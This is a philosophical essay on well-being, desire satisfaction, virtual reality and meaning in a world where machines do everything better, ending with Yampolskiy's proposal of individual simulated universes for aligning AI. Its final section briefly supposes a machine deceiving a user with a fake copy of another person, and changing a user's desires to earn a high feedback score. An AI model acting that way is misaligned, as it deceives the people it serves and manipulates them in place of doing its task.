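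The machine in Yampolskiy's proposal, which keeps adjusting a private universe to its owner's values, would face all of these problems. If it acted on Ruth's actual desires, it would sometimes serve her the cherry pie. If it acted on her informed desires, she might get a houseful of caviar. If it simulated an ideal adviser, its builders would first have to define goodwill towards her without appealing to her desires.

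### The free drug

Parfit describes an addict who injects a drug every morning to satisfy a craving. The injections give him no pleasure, and he has a weaker desire not to be addicted. On what Parfit calls summative theories, satisfied desires add to a person's well-being and frustrated desires subtract from it, by amounts that depend on their strength. Suppose the craving has a strength of 8, the desire not to be addicted has a strength of 3, and each counts once a day. Over a year, the satisfied craving adds 365 × 8 = 2,920 points and the frustrated desire subtracts 365 × 3 = 1,095, so the addiction leaves him 1,825 points better off. Parfit can't believe that the injections improve the addict's life, so he sees this result as a problem for summative theories.

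Parfit recommends counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, and he took the morning cravings into account in forming it. Parfit rejects the alternative of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in agony would rather not have her intense desire for the agony to stop, so under that rule the desire wouldn't count and the agony couldn't be bad for her.

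Parfit's other example in support of global preferences resembles the choice between a human life and an oyster's. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life in which each day is barely worth living. Adding up satisfied desires favours the long life if it lasts long enough, but Parfit prefers the fifty years.

Heathwood replies with a chain of comparisons. A life of a hundred years, each 95% as good as a year of the original fifty, seems better than the original life. Doubling the length again, with another 5% drop in quality, seems better still. After ninety such steps, each year is only about 1% as good as at the start, yet every step seemed to be an improvement. If every step really is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the long, drab life is better than the original. A few philosophers deny that it is transitive, but anyone else who sides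 with Parfit has to say which step fails to make the life better.

Heathwood also doubts that the drug case is coherent. On Parfit's account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The addict wants the injection while he is having it, so it should be a harmless daily pleasure in guaranteed supply, much like morning coffee. This is a good reply to Parfit, but it is weaker against people who think that someone can want a thing intensely without enjoying it, as the psychologist Kent Berridge argues happens in addiction.

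Heathwood (2019) uses a similar distinction in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* People "want" some things only in the sense that they are disposed to go after them, while other things genuinely appeal to them. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off. The man isn't after music or news, and it is hard to see how switching on a radio benefits him. Similarly, a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes gets what he most wants at every moment, which is not to smoke, but has a dreadful month. If only genuine attraction counts, both cases make sense, because neither man finds what he gets appealing.

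Unlike the global theory, this theory covers animals and people who never think about their lives as a whole. It also implies that designers could not raise people's well-being by installing easily satisfied compulsions, though they could still do so by installing attractions.

### When a designer changes the desires

In Heathwood's guide to Parfit, a billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life". You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, make friends with people you have no wish to know, and take up a career that doesn't interest you. You could never see your family or present friends again. But a "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of it and stop you missing your old life. Far more of your desires would be satisfied than if you declined.

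Heathwood suspects that very few people with decent lives would even consider the offer. Whether they would be better off accepting it depends on which desires we use to judge the new life. It would be a disaster judged by the desires they have now, but better than their old life judged by the desires they would have while living it.

Judging every option by present desires gives odd results. Someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if she did, would count as better off with her usual dull dinner. The Brand-New Life would also be the worse life for people if they refused it but the better one if they accepted it, because its desires would then become their actual desires.

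Parfit describes a similar problem, in which he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it. That doesn't prove he chose well, because he might never have regretted going to the party either. He proposes comparing how strongly he would favour each option if he took it. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, then reading gives him the better evening.

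Heathwood agrees, and accepts that the Brand-New Life the billionaire offers would be better for him. He says he would still turn it down and denies that this would be irrational, though he leaves open what would make the refusal rational. His position is consistent, since a person can reasonably aim at things other than what is best for her. But it gives little guidance to anyone designing a future. Ruth wants the boats in her harbour to survive the winter. A designer could build a better breakwater or make her want whatever the sea does, and if lives are judged by whether desires are satisfied, the second might make her life go better.

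People also do this to themselves. Someone who can't get what she wants may stop wanting it, as Aesop's fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to explain why this change seems unfortunate, since the person now has everything she wants. Yet some adaptation is sensible. A climber who loses a leg and comes to love sailing has adjusted her desires to what is possible without fooling herself. So desire theorists need a way to tell good changes in desire from bad ones.

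One safeguard is to forbid altering a person's desires unless she understands the change and agrees to it. This would rule out a company brainwashing her with subliminal advertising into wanting a gadget. But children don't consent to the upbringing that forms their desires, and a mind built from scratch has no earlier self to ask. A person can also consent too easily, because she has no decent alternative or because somebody shaped her earlier desires so that she would accept the offer. Even valid consent doesn't make a change good for the person who agrees to it, so Ruth could validly consent to the complacency pill and be making a terrible mistake.

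Another test is whether the person endorses the change. Endorsement afterwards is nearly worthless as evidence when the change itself produces it, as the pill does. Endorsement beforehand is better evidence, but requiring it would rule out the unfamiliar cuisine that a reluctant diner would have loved. Requiring both is stricter, but a designer can get around it by taking small steps. Suppose the designer reduces Ruth's ambition by 1% a month, and each month she approves of the next reduction and is content with the last. After nineteen years she has about a tenth of her original ambition, a reduction she would have refused at the start.

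A process test judges a desire by how it arose. Perhaps a desire is legitimate if it grew out of learning, experience and reflection, and suspect if something bypassed them. This test rightly treats the desire produced by the billionaire's pill as suspect. But it would also cast suspicion on a desire to see friends that returns when a drug lifts somebody's depression, since the drug bypasses reflection too, and few people would object to that. A patient designer could also pass the test by showing Ruth only true facts and giving her only real experiences, all selected to lead her to the desire the designer had in mind. Heathwood doesn't use a process test and would count desires whether or not they are autonomous, provided that their objects genuinely appeal to the person.

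Much of the difficulty comes from using these tests to decide both whether Ruth is well off now and whether anyone was entitled to change her. Consent and process seem more relevant to the second question. A desire theorist can say that the altered Ruth benefits from getting what she wants, but that the designer still wronged her. Anyone who thinks she is also badly off needs a measure of her good that the designer couldn't change along with her desires.

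Parfit ends by suggesting a hybrid view, on which having knowledge and loving relationships while strongly wanting them could be good for people, even if neither the having nor the wanting would be worth much alone. Some hedonists notice that knowledge seems worthless to a person who gets no enjoyment from it, and they conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. Their conclusion assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which the hybrid view denies. On the hybrid view, making Ruth want whatever she has would help her only if what she has is worth wanting. Somebody would still have to decide what is worth wanting, so the charge of élitism would return.

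### Whether virtual things are real

A virtual world could leave Ruth's desires alone and try to satisfy them. Whether it can succeed depends partly on what virtual things are.

Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, holds that virtual reality is genuine reality. The objects there are real, what happens there really happens, and a person could lead a fully meaningful life there. One of his arguments is that virtual boats collide with virtual piers and make Ruth see things, and only data structures inside a computer have those effects. So virtual boats are data structures. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, explains that data structures consist at the lowest level of bits, which are typically transistors at a high or low voltage. Different parts of the hardware may store the boat at different times, much as a tornado is made of different air at different times.

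Chalmers also lists five ways in which something may count as real: it exists, it has causal powers, it doesn't depend on anybody's mind, it is roughly as people believe it to be, or it is a genuine member of its kind, unlike a fake Rolex. According to Koch's *Chalmers on virtual reality*, Chalmers grants that objects in an ordinary virtual world are real in only the first four ways. A virtual car is a real digital object, but it isn't a genuine car. Whether an object is as people believe it to be also depends on the user. If Ruth forgot that she was in a simulation, as Yampolskiy thinks users probably should, she would be under the illusion that her boat was physical.

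McDonnell and Wildman (2020) reject realism about virtual objects. They draw on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a work serves as a prop in a game of make-believe. A reader of *Dracula* who comes to a passage headed "Mina Harker's Journal" imagines reading a diary, though only the book is real. In the same way, the computer and its display guide users to imagine a harbour. These props exist and constrain what users should imagine, but there is no virtual harbour.

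Koch defends a related view with an example of two people who dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out *The Lord of the Rings*. The performers exist, have effects, don't depend on any onlooker's mind and fool hardly anyone. They meet the same four conditions as a virtual car, but what they are doing is still fiction. The causal argument would also wrongly imply that the performer playing Gandalf is Gandalf, because he has all the causal powers on display.

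This is a strong objection to using the checklist as a proof of realism. Chalmers says that role-playing makes such cases fictional, and that two people who talk in Second Life needn't be playing roles. Koch agrees that they really meet and talk, but he says the café they are sitting in, the beach outside and the coffee are fictional.

Fraser finds problems both with treating virtual objects as imaginary and with treating them as data structures. People who play Tetris don't seem to be imagining anything, since they just see blocks moving. But players also sort virtual objects in ways that don't follow the data structures. In *Super Mario Bros.*, small Mario and tall Mario could be two data structures, and players would still treat them as one character who has grown. If the story had been that a taller twin takes his place, they would count two characters. Fraser proposes that virtual objects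 are social objects, which depend on states of a computer but also on social practices that help to settle which states count as which object. So if engineers replaced every byte that stored Ruth's old boat, it could still be her boat, because everyone in the harbour would treat it as hers.

For many desires, the dispute over whether virtual things are real matters less than it appears to, because satisfying a desire depends on whether the person gets what they wanted. Rodley worries that Chalmers's answer to Nozick fails if virtual things turn out not to be real. But if Ruth wants a car, a virtual one won't do on any of these views. If she wants to talk to her brother, both Chalmers and Koch allow that she can really do so in a virtual café. Some things also count as genuine because of what they do, wherever they do it, as when a sum worked out correctly in a virtual world is a correct sum.

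Where a person grew up may also matter. Chalmers thinks that if we have all always lived in a simulation, real cars are digital. By similar reasoning, a child raised entirely inside Ruth's harbour might mean a digital thing by the word "boat", and a digital boat could fully satisfy her wish for one. Ruth learned the word outside the harbour, so the same boat might not be what she means when she wishes for a boat.

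### Four desires in three futures

Suppose Ruth wants to reach a summit, be loved, prove an open theorem and see hunger end. In the table, she keeps these desires and knows where she is. Suppose also that the characters in her private universe have no feelings, that some people in the physical world are still hungry, and that the state of pure pleasure leaves no room for any other thought or activity.

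| Ruth's desire | Private universe | Shared virtual world | State of pure pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a summit | Yes, if she wants a hard climb that she could fail; no, if she wants a physical mountain | Yes, if she wants a hard climb or a peak that other climbers there recognise; no, if she wants a physical mountain | No, assuming that reaching a summit requires climbing |
| Have someone love her | No, if only the characters inside could love her | Yes, if a real person there comes to love her | Only if somebody outside still loves her and she needn't be aware of it |
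| Prove an open theorem | Yes, if she finds a valid proof herself and nobody outside got there first | Yes, on the same assumptions, and other people can check the proof | No, because a feeling of insight isn't a proof |
| See hunger end | Only if hunger ends outside and true news of it reaches her | Only if hunger ends outside, though she may be able to help from within | No, because she couldn't notice it even if it happened |

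Whether reaching the summit satisfies Ruth's desire is harder to judge than the table suggests. A universe that constantly adjusts to her values might make the slope easier whenever she was about to give up. If so, she couldn't really have failed, and reaching the top wouldn't satisfy a desire to succeed at something difficult. For that, she would need a world that stayed fixed while she climbed.

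Whether Ruth's desire for love can be satisfied in a virtual world depends on whose love she wants. If she wants Tom to love her, a perfect imitation of Tom doesn't satisfy the desire, whether or not the imitation has feelings. If she would accept love from anyone, a conscious character could satisfy it. But somebody would have designed that character to love her, so the doubts about engineered desires would apply to him, and there would also be questions about what people owe to simulated beings. In a shared world, the love can come from someone with a life of his own.

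Even if everything in a virtual world is make-believe, one user can presumably still really love another. *Virtual fictional actions* addresses a related objection, that fictionalists can't explain the real moral harm of acts such as groping on virtual social platforms. The paper's answer treats users as actors or characters within the fiction. If an actor can really hurt a colleague on stage, he can presumably also fall in love with her there.

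The example of hunger shows most clearly how the versions of the desire theory differ. Imagine that hunger ends while Ruth is in bliss and she never finds out. Her wish to *see* it end has failed, but she presumably also wanted it simply to end. If every desire counts, the end of hunger makes her life go better. If she has to be aware of the outcome, it doesn't. On Parfit's Success Theory, it matters what she did before. If she had only hoped for an end to hunger, the outcome would concern other people's lives, like the stranger's recovery. If she had spent twenty years breeding the wheat that made the difference, her life's work would have succeeded.

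Pure pleasure does badly in the table because Ruth still wants other things. A designer could replace all four of her desires with a single desire for the bliss to continue. That desire would be satisfied at every moment, and Heathwood's restriction wouldn't exclude it, because the bliss would genuinely appeal to her. The desire theory therefore can't rule out a future of pure pleasure for people whose desires have changed to fit it, unless we judge that future by the desires they had before.

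Ruth's desire to prove an open theorem depends least on where she is, since a valid proof is valid anywhere. But if a machine has already proved the theorem, it is no longer open, and her desire can't be satisfied by finding her own proof, even if that proof takes just as much effort and is just as elegant. A private universe could hide the machine's result from her, and she would then wrongly believe that she had got what she wanted.

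## Whether activity has a point when machines do everything better

Suppose a machine has proved a theorem that Ruth wanted to prove. She could leave its proof unread and spend perhaps ten years looking for her own, even though she could have the answer in a second. In Bostrom's solved world, machines can supply the result of nearly anything she might do, so wanting a result no longer gives her a reason to do the work.

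Let *r* be the value of the result Ruth would produce, *m* the value of the result a machine would produce for her without any burden on her, *c* the burden of her effort, and *d* any value in doing the work herself. She has reason to do it herself only if *r* + *d* − *c* > *m*. Suppose she jogs for her health, which is worth 10 to her. She gains 1 from the fresh air and loses 3 through sore knees and lost time. Today jogging leaves her with 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 and staying in bed leaves her with nothing, so she jogs. If tiny robots can give her the same health overnight, staying in bed is worth 10, and she has reason to jog only if she values the run itself at more than 3.

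Most philosophers who think activity would still have a point argue that *d* is large. Others look for results that a machine can't produce because it matters who did the work, which makes *m* small. But *d* may fall once people can have the result without doing the activity. A review of *Deep Utopia* in Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's finding that many activities people call intrinsically valuable owe much of their appeal to being useful, and become less appealing when a person's help is no longer useful. A gardener may sincerely say that she grows beans for the love of it, and still lose interest when nobody needs them.

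### What people would lose besides their jobs

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe what people could lose at work apart from a wage. They say an achievement is greater if its product is more valuable, if the person's own contribution is larger and owes less to luck, if it takes her more effort, and if she does it voluntarily. Engineers who design a car and let machines build it still do the creative part, but people who assemble a car designed by an algorithm don't, even if they work just as hard. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an achievement gap. There may be nobody to praise for what a machine does well, just as nobody seems to be to blame in the better-known responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm.

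*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of this thesis, that automation may open achievement gaps in some kinds of work, from a strong one, that it may leave workers with fewer chances of achievement overall. The article argues against the strong version by describing cases in which automation makes work more meaningful. This is a good reply as long as people still have useful things to do. For example, a doctor whose software reads the routine scans can spend her day on the difficult ones, but in a solved world the software would read those too.

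Under what Bostrom calls "deep redundancy", machines would make human effort unnecessary in people's projects outside work as well as in their jobs. He told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities give human lives their shape, as an exoskeleton holds an insect together. He wonders whether people without those necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs". Even keeping a friend company might stop being useful if AI companions were better at it.

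Bringing up children is harder to assess because another person's interests are at stake. The philosopher Harvey Lederman explains Bostrom's argument in his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. A robot could teach a child to read without ever losing patience, so a parent who would sometimes snap at the child would be selfish to get in the way. Only Ruth gains or loses from her decision whether to jog, but if she puts her son to bed herself, *d* is largely her benefit and the difference between *m* and *r* is a loss to him.

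Still, this argument doesn't show that parents should stand aside unless a child's interests come first however small the difference. Bostrom says only that such a parent would be *slightly* harming the child. Parents already make their children slightly worse off for their own sake, as when they move a happy child to a new school so that they can take a more interesting job, and few people think this is always wrong. Lederman adds that much care meets small needs, so the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. The child may also want his mother in particular. The Independent gives a child's drawing for its parents as one of the few things an AI couldn't do better, and a bedtime story may be another.

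### Obstacles that people choose

Bernard Suits, whom Mitchell counts among the founders of game studies (*Reconsidering The Grasshopper*), answered this question in his 1978 dialogue *The Grasshopper*. Its hero, taken from Aesop's fable, would rather play than work. Suits imagines a future in which machines read people's minds and build a house for anyone who thinks of one. Nobody there has to do one thing in order to get another, so only games are left to do, and the Grasshopper concludes that playing games is the ideal of human existence.

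Suits defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In his fuller definition, a player tries to achieve some state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow, and the rules forbid more efficient means. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

In golf, for example, Ruth wants to get her ball into eighteen holes, one after another. The efficient way is to carry it round the course and drop it in. Ruth could finish in an hour that way, and a machine might finish in a minute, but neither would have played golf. Bostrom uses the same example and says that the restriction to a golf club is part of the player's goal. A shortcut gets the ball into the hole but doesn't give Ruth what she wants, so for her *m* is zero. A robot with a club might play much better than Ruth, but that wouldn't meet her goal of playing the round herself.

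Machines that play better could take away a player's chance of being the best. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired because he felt that even as the number one human he would no longer be at the top. A player who wants to improve, or to beat her sister, doesn't have this problem.

Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement gives Suits some support. They think Sedol's eighteen world titles were neither good nor bad objectively, yet deserve praise for the excellence he showed in winning them. By the same reasoning, a good round of golf could be an achievement in a solved world. Its product would be worthless, but the golfer's contribution and effort could be as great as ever. Her play might even be more voluntary than that of today's professionals, since she wouldn't need the money. But a solved world would lack achievements with valuable products.

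Suits foresaw that people might mind this. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that a life spent on games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the computers. Suits also gives a designer almost no idea of what the games would be like, though in a later essay he promised games so subtle that people would regard their inventors as "the ludic Einsteins of the future".

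Astral Codex Ten doubts that even familiar sports would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands how talent and training combine. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes exactly how much she would lift after two years of perfect training, the winner would be whichever of a few genetically gifted people never missed a session. A competitor who took a day off for his mother's funeral would lose. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win.

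This objection works better against elite contests than against games in general. If Ruth is forecast to lift ninety kilos after two years of training, she still has to do the training, and she may be proud when she lifts them. Games in which opponents react to each other are also harder to predict. The review acknowledges that a model might only be able to give a baseball team a 78.6% chance of winning.

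A shortcut that is always available may do more damage. Astral Codex Ten reports Bostrom's view that climbers can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and everyone knows that this is cheating. But hiring a helicopter takes money and planning, while a climber in a solved world might only have to whisper for help. She would know at every step that she could stop being cold and frightened, and she might find it hard to believe she was in danger.

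Bostrom briefly mentions zones in which the machines don't operate, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if she lies there shouting that she regrets her choice. A safe word would save her, but it would also bring back the reliance on machines that the zone was meant to remove.

### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) develops Suits's idea into a programme. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that societies should hasten its end. He is more worried about automation in the rest of life, which he thinks undermines achievement, makes the world harder to understand, distracts and manipulates people, and turns them into passive recipients of benefits.

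One remedy is what he calls a Cyborg Utopia, in which people merge with machines to keep up with them. An enhanced Ruth might still be the first to prove a theorem. The other is a Virtual Utopia, in which people give up trying to stay relevant in the physical world. They would live largely in virtual worlds that machines sustain, playing games and forming communities to suit different values.

Danaher defends the cyborg option at length but prefers the virtual one. Merging with machines might let humans regain some of what they have lost to them, but it carries practical and ethical risks, and he isn't sure the result would be very utopian. People who had to keep upgrading themselves to stay useful would also be back in something like the labour market he wants to abolish. In a Virtual Utopia, people needn't compete with machines. Danaher admits that this looks like giving up, but replies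 that much of what people now call reality is virtual and much of what they call virtual is real. Money might be an example, since a banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable.

Danaher's own theory of meaning makes his Virtual Utopia harder to defend. *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023) quotes his view that people lead meaningful lives only if they find what they do fulfilling and also make some positive difference to the world. The obvious ways to make a difference are to contribute to the good, the true or the beautiful. Danaher expects machines to take over most scientific discovery and much of the work of meeting people's needs, though he is less sure about art. Winning at golf doesn't do people good or create beauty, so a life of games can be meaningful by his standard only if the players also make beautiful things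 or do each other some good.

In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther accept that automation opens an achievement gap but deny that game-like virtual worlds could adequately fill it. They propose various kinds of social work and more passive ways of relating to meaningful things instead. Bostrom's argument about child-rearing can also be made against social work. If a machine comforts the lonely better than Ruth does, she needs some reason to keep visiting them. The passive part of the proposal is more secure, because a machine cannot admire a poem for her.

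Cea and colleagues criticise Danaher from the perspective of *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures. On this view, people, their communities and nature depend on one another, and a good life keeps them in balance. Cea and colleagues object that a Virtual Utopia would needlessly add to the environmental damage of automation, make human relationships depend on technology, and cut people off further from nature.

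The environmental objection to virtual worlds depends on what people would do instead. People who spent their free time in virtual worlds might use fewer resources than people who spent it flying round the world. Dependence on technology is a more serious worry, especially if one company or machine runs the virtual world where all Ruth's friends are, but people would depend on technology for much of life in any solved world.

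Their point about nature is the hardest to answer. If a relationship with an actual river is part of a good life, a simulated river can't replace it, however convincing. But *buen vivir* has a version of the original problem, because machines might look after the river better than the people who live beside it. Its defenders would need to explain why the people should still do it. They could say that caring for the river is part of belonging to it, so it matters who does the caring. Cea and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative needs further development.

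### Which challenges could fill a life

Golf is a pleasant way to spend a Saturday, but it is hard to imagine it occupying someone for a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, wrote a series of essays called Fun Theory that tries to describe what a challenge would need to hold someone's interest that long. He condensed the series into a list of rules, *31 Laws of Fun*.

Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that matter only for their results, such as curing cancer, from activities in which the doing matters too. Suppose someone has worked on a cure for twenty years, growing in skill and making friends, and a superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have in solving the problem. A runner, by contrast, wants to run the race as well as win it. He thinks a race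 is worth having only if the rivals and the chance of losing are real, the runner uses her own strength and will, and somebody is there to experience it.

According to Yudkowsky, only activities people do for their own sake, like running a race, can give life a purpose in the long run, since a cure for cancer leaves the researcher with nothing further to do. But people value many of the best activities both for their own sake and for their results. A researcher may have found twenty years of work on a cure absorbing because there were patients who needed it. If they had all recovered long ago, the same experiments would be a puzzle, which might not interest her.

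One of several rules that apply to design is to judge a utopia by a typical day in it, rather than by how people feel when they first hear of it. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he need never work again, but might be bored two months later. A designer of virtual worlds should therefore worry less about Ruth's first morning in her harbour than about an ordinary day in her thirtieth year there.

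Yudkowsky would also clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges rather than eliminate work. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. The challenges have to grow with the person. People who become cleverer get bored sooner, but they can also take on problems they couldn't understand before. He therefore wants their intelligence to grow just fast enough for them to make sense of their experience. He also wants novelty, preferably the kind that teaches people something, and work that people do with their own brains and bodies or with tools they understand how to build.

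Bostrom worries less about novelty. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one she drank a century earlier. If people ever exhausted the supply of interesting art, he suggests, they could adjust what they find interesting. Yudkowsky would change the environment before changing anybody's mind, and his position is stronger, because adjusting people's tastes whenever they run out of interesting art is a mild version of the complacency pill. The tea is a better example, since nobody has to alter the drinker, but it gives her a pleasant half hour and no challenge.

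Another rule is that events should have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky says that one great video game after another doesn't make a life story. A reader of the list objected that players can carry lessons from one virtual experience into the next. That's true, and friendships made in a game can outlast it too. But if players can reset whatever goes wrong, nothing they do in the game will matter for long. Events in Ruth's harbour have lasting consequences because nobody is allowed to restore the nine boats. That rule is as artificial as any in golf, but the owners are really angry and Ruth has to live among them.

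### Purposes that come from other people

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom begins his own answer with pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but perhaps the most important single thing. He then adds what he calls experience texture, the richer content that pleasure can accompany, as when a person enjoys beauty or understands a truth. Someone could have both and still do nothing all day, so he adds autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake, and artificial purposes like the golfer's to direct that activity.

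An artificial purpose may still seem fake, because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Bostrom therefore looks for purposes that people don't just make up. Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. If Ann has a machine do it, Ben doesn't get what he wants, so she has a real reason to do it herself. In the terms used earlier, *m* is small because the machine can't produce the result Ben wants.

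Bostrom extends this to friends and suggests that people could adopt preferences to give each other something to do. Astral Codex Ten fairly criticizes this idea as gimmicky, imagining one person who vows to be sad unless another climbs Everest. If Ben wants Ann to climb only because she needs a purpose, and Ann climbs only because Ben wants her to, neither cares about the climb, and Ben could spare them both the trouble by dropping his wish.

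Ordinary cases avoid this circularity. When Ruth's brother asks her to speak at his wedding, he wants to hear what his sister has to say about him, not to keep her busy. A wittier speech from a machine wouldn't give him that. Traditions can work in the same way. Bostrom says that if a village sent robots to perform its harvest ritual, it wouldn't have kept up the tradition. A religious fast is similar, since no robot can fast for the believer.

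Purposes like these depend on what other people keep wanting. If Ruth's friends come to prefer AI companions, she can't become useful to them again by deciding to value being useful. Bostrom accepts that this might happen and isn't sure it would be bad. He says a generation that grew up with such companions might regard the preference for humans as a hang-up. Whether people still need each other would therefore depend partly on choices that a whole community makes, perhaps without noticing.

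Bostrom also thinks that solving the urgent problems would reveal what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but hidden by the sun. People who take up family history after retiring may have noticed this. But the comparison assumes that the values already exist, and it doesn't show that they are important enough to build a life around. They might seem important only because nothing else was left.

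A person could enjoy all these things and still feel that her life lacked meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if human effort made no difference. Bostrom answers that people could orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he develops a theory of meaning on which this can be enough. In his review, Hammerton grants that the theory is plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories. He adds that Bostrom suggests great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't say how to weigh them against that loss.

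Hammerton's complaint is justified. The claim that a solved world would be better overall depends on weighing its benefits against the loss of useful work, and listing more pleasures and pastimes doesn't do that. People who say that nothing could make up for this loss have just as much need for a way to compare the two.

### Grief for work that people needed

Lederman says that since ChatGPT was released, he has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. He asks whether this dread is a response to an irreparable loss of value, and considers discovery and service separately.

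Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, and that being first doesn't matter in itself. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering.

The example is less decisive than he thinks. Fleming's work saved so many people that any value in being first would be hard to notice beside that benefit. A discovery with no practical use would be a better test. If a mathematician spent her life proving a theorem and then learned that someone had proved it a century earlier, she would probably feel that she had lost something, even though she understood the theorem just as well.

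Lederman thinks service, by contrast, is good in itself. A nurse's life goes better because she meets other people's needs, and something valuable would be lost if nobody needed her help. But he denies that people would be worse off overall. He says that most work is bad, and that it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship and new kinds of art to more than make up for the loss.

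He compares his feelings to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. People there once relied on chestnuts for food, and the dialects have words for every stage of a chestnut's life. Few young people speak them now. The old people grieve for what has gone, but he doesn't hear them wishing for the days when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

Lederman also suspects that pessimists like his former self are mistaking the way they grew up for a fundamental truth about value. But people who grew up in a solved world would probably be content with it, and their contentment would owe as much to upbringing as his dread does. His remark about narcissism is a better argument, because anyone who wants to keep necessary work has to want some people to go on needing help, and that is hard to say to those people.

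In a comment under the essay, Jason Polak objected to Lederman's point that people still do the high jump although machines can fly. Polak wrote that spectators want to see a human jump, but that with art and ideas people are interested in the finished product. Lederman replied that people might change what they value in art and ideas. Perhaps they will, but that may not be much comfort to novelists who have already lost their readers to better books.

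Lederman also worries that the machines' work might become as incomprehensible to people as human work is to a cockroach. He says he is no star, but he now understands enough science and art to feel part of a common effort, and he would then lose that feeling. Games wouldn't restore it. Enhancing people's minds might, but a person changed that much might have little in common with their former self.

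For those who stay as they are, Lederman suggests that some understanding is good in its own right, even if someone else reached it first. Ruth can have that good, because a machine that proves her theorem can't understand it for her. But if engineers could install the understanding overnight, she would have a reason to spend ten years looking for her own proof only if the search itself was worth something to her.

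## How a civilisation of virtual worlds would be built

Virtual worlds could give people challenges worth taking up for their own sake, but somebody would have to decide how many worlds to build, who shares them and who operates the computers they run on. Yampolskiy came to these questions through AI safety, by asking how a superintelligence could serve everyone when people want incompatible things.

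### One universe per person

Yampolskiy divides the task of aligning a machine with humanity into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the combination. He assumes that someone will manage the first part and sets the third aside. He considers combining values the hardest part, and perhaps impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

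Voting theory gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose three people rank three possible worlds. One prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever world the machine picks, a majority would prefer another.

Merging people's values means finding a single world that fits everyone's values acceptably well. Yampolskiy would instead give each person a simulated universe, which the machine would choose to suit only that person.

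Suppose Omar wants to race cars through a harbour town every night, and Ruth wants the same town silent after dark. On a scale from 0 to 10, racing gives Omar 10 and Ruth 0, silence gives Ruth 10 and Omar 0, and alternating nights might give each of them 5. If each has their own virtual town, they both get 10 and don't need to negotiate.

Suppose Omar also wants Ruth to pray at dawn. His score now depends on what happens in both universes, so the machine can no longer optimise each one separately. It could give him a copy of Ruth who prays. If he knows it is a copy, he hasn't got what he wanted, and if he doesn't know, the machine is deceiving him.

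Yampolskiy allows for part of this problem. He claims that his proposal is better for everybody except those who want other people's values served less well. But that exception includes people who aren't spiteful, such as Omar, who may believe that he is saving Ruth's soul, and anyone who wants nobody to torture animals in any universe.

Friendly wishes can also conflict. If Ruth and Omar want to be neighbours, they have to share a town, and they will argue about racing again. Even in separate universes, they would have to share computing power. If there are 100 units of it, and Ruth's universe needs 60 while Omar's needs 70, one of them must accept less. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, so ordinary wishes might all fit. But two people who each want the largest universe can't both have it, just as the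 billionaires can't all own the largest yacht.

Designing a virtual world that suits even one person is hard. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality from an online project that tried to word wishes without loopholes. The wish specifies that a person can change their age by repeating a set phrase five times, yet he still considers it far from foolproof. A machine could instead learn what people want from feedback. He suggests asking users for their opinions while they are inside their universe, after they have watched recordings of themselves from outside it, and after they have tried other universes.

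But a machine built to get a high score from Ruth could change Ruth instead of her universe, and Yampolskiy assumes that a well-aligned one wouldn't. His suggestion that users forget they are in a simulation also makes the feedback less useful, because Ruth can't compare her universe with others or ask to leave it while she has forgotten.

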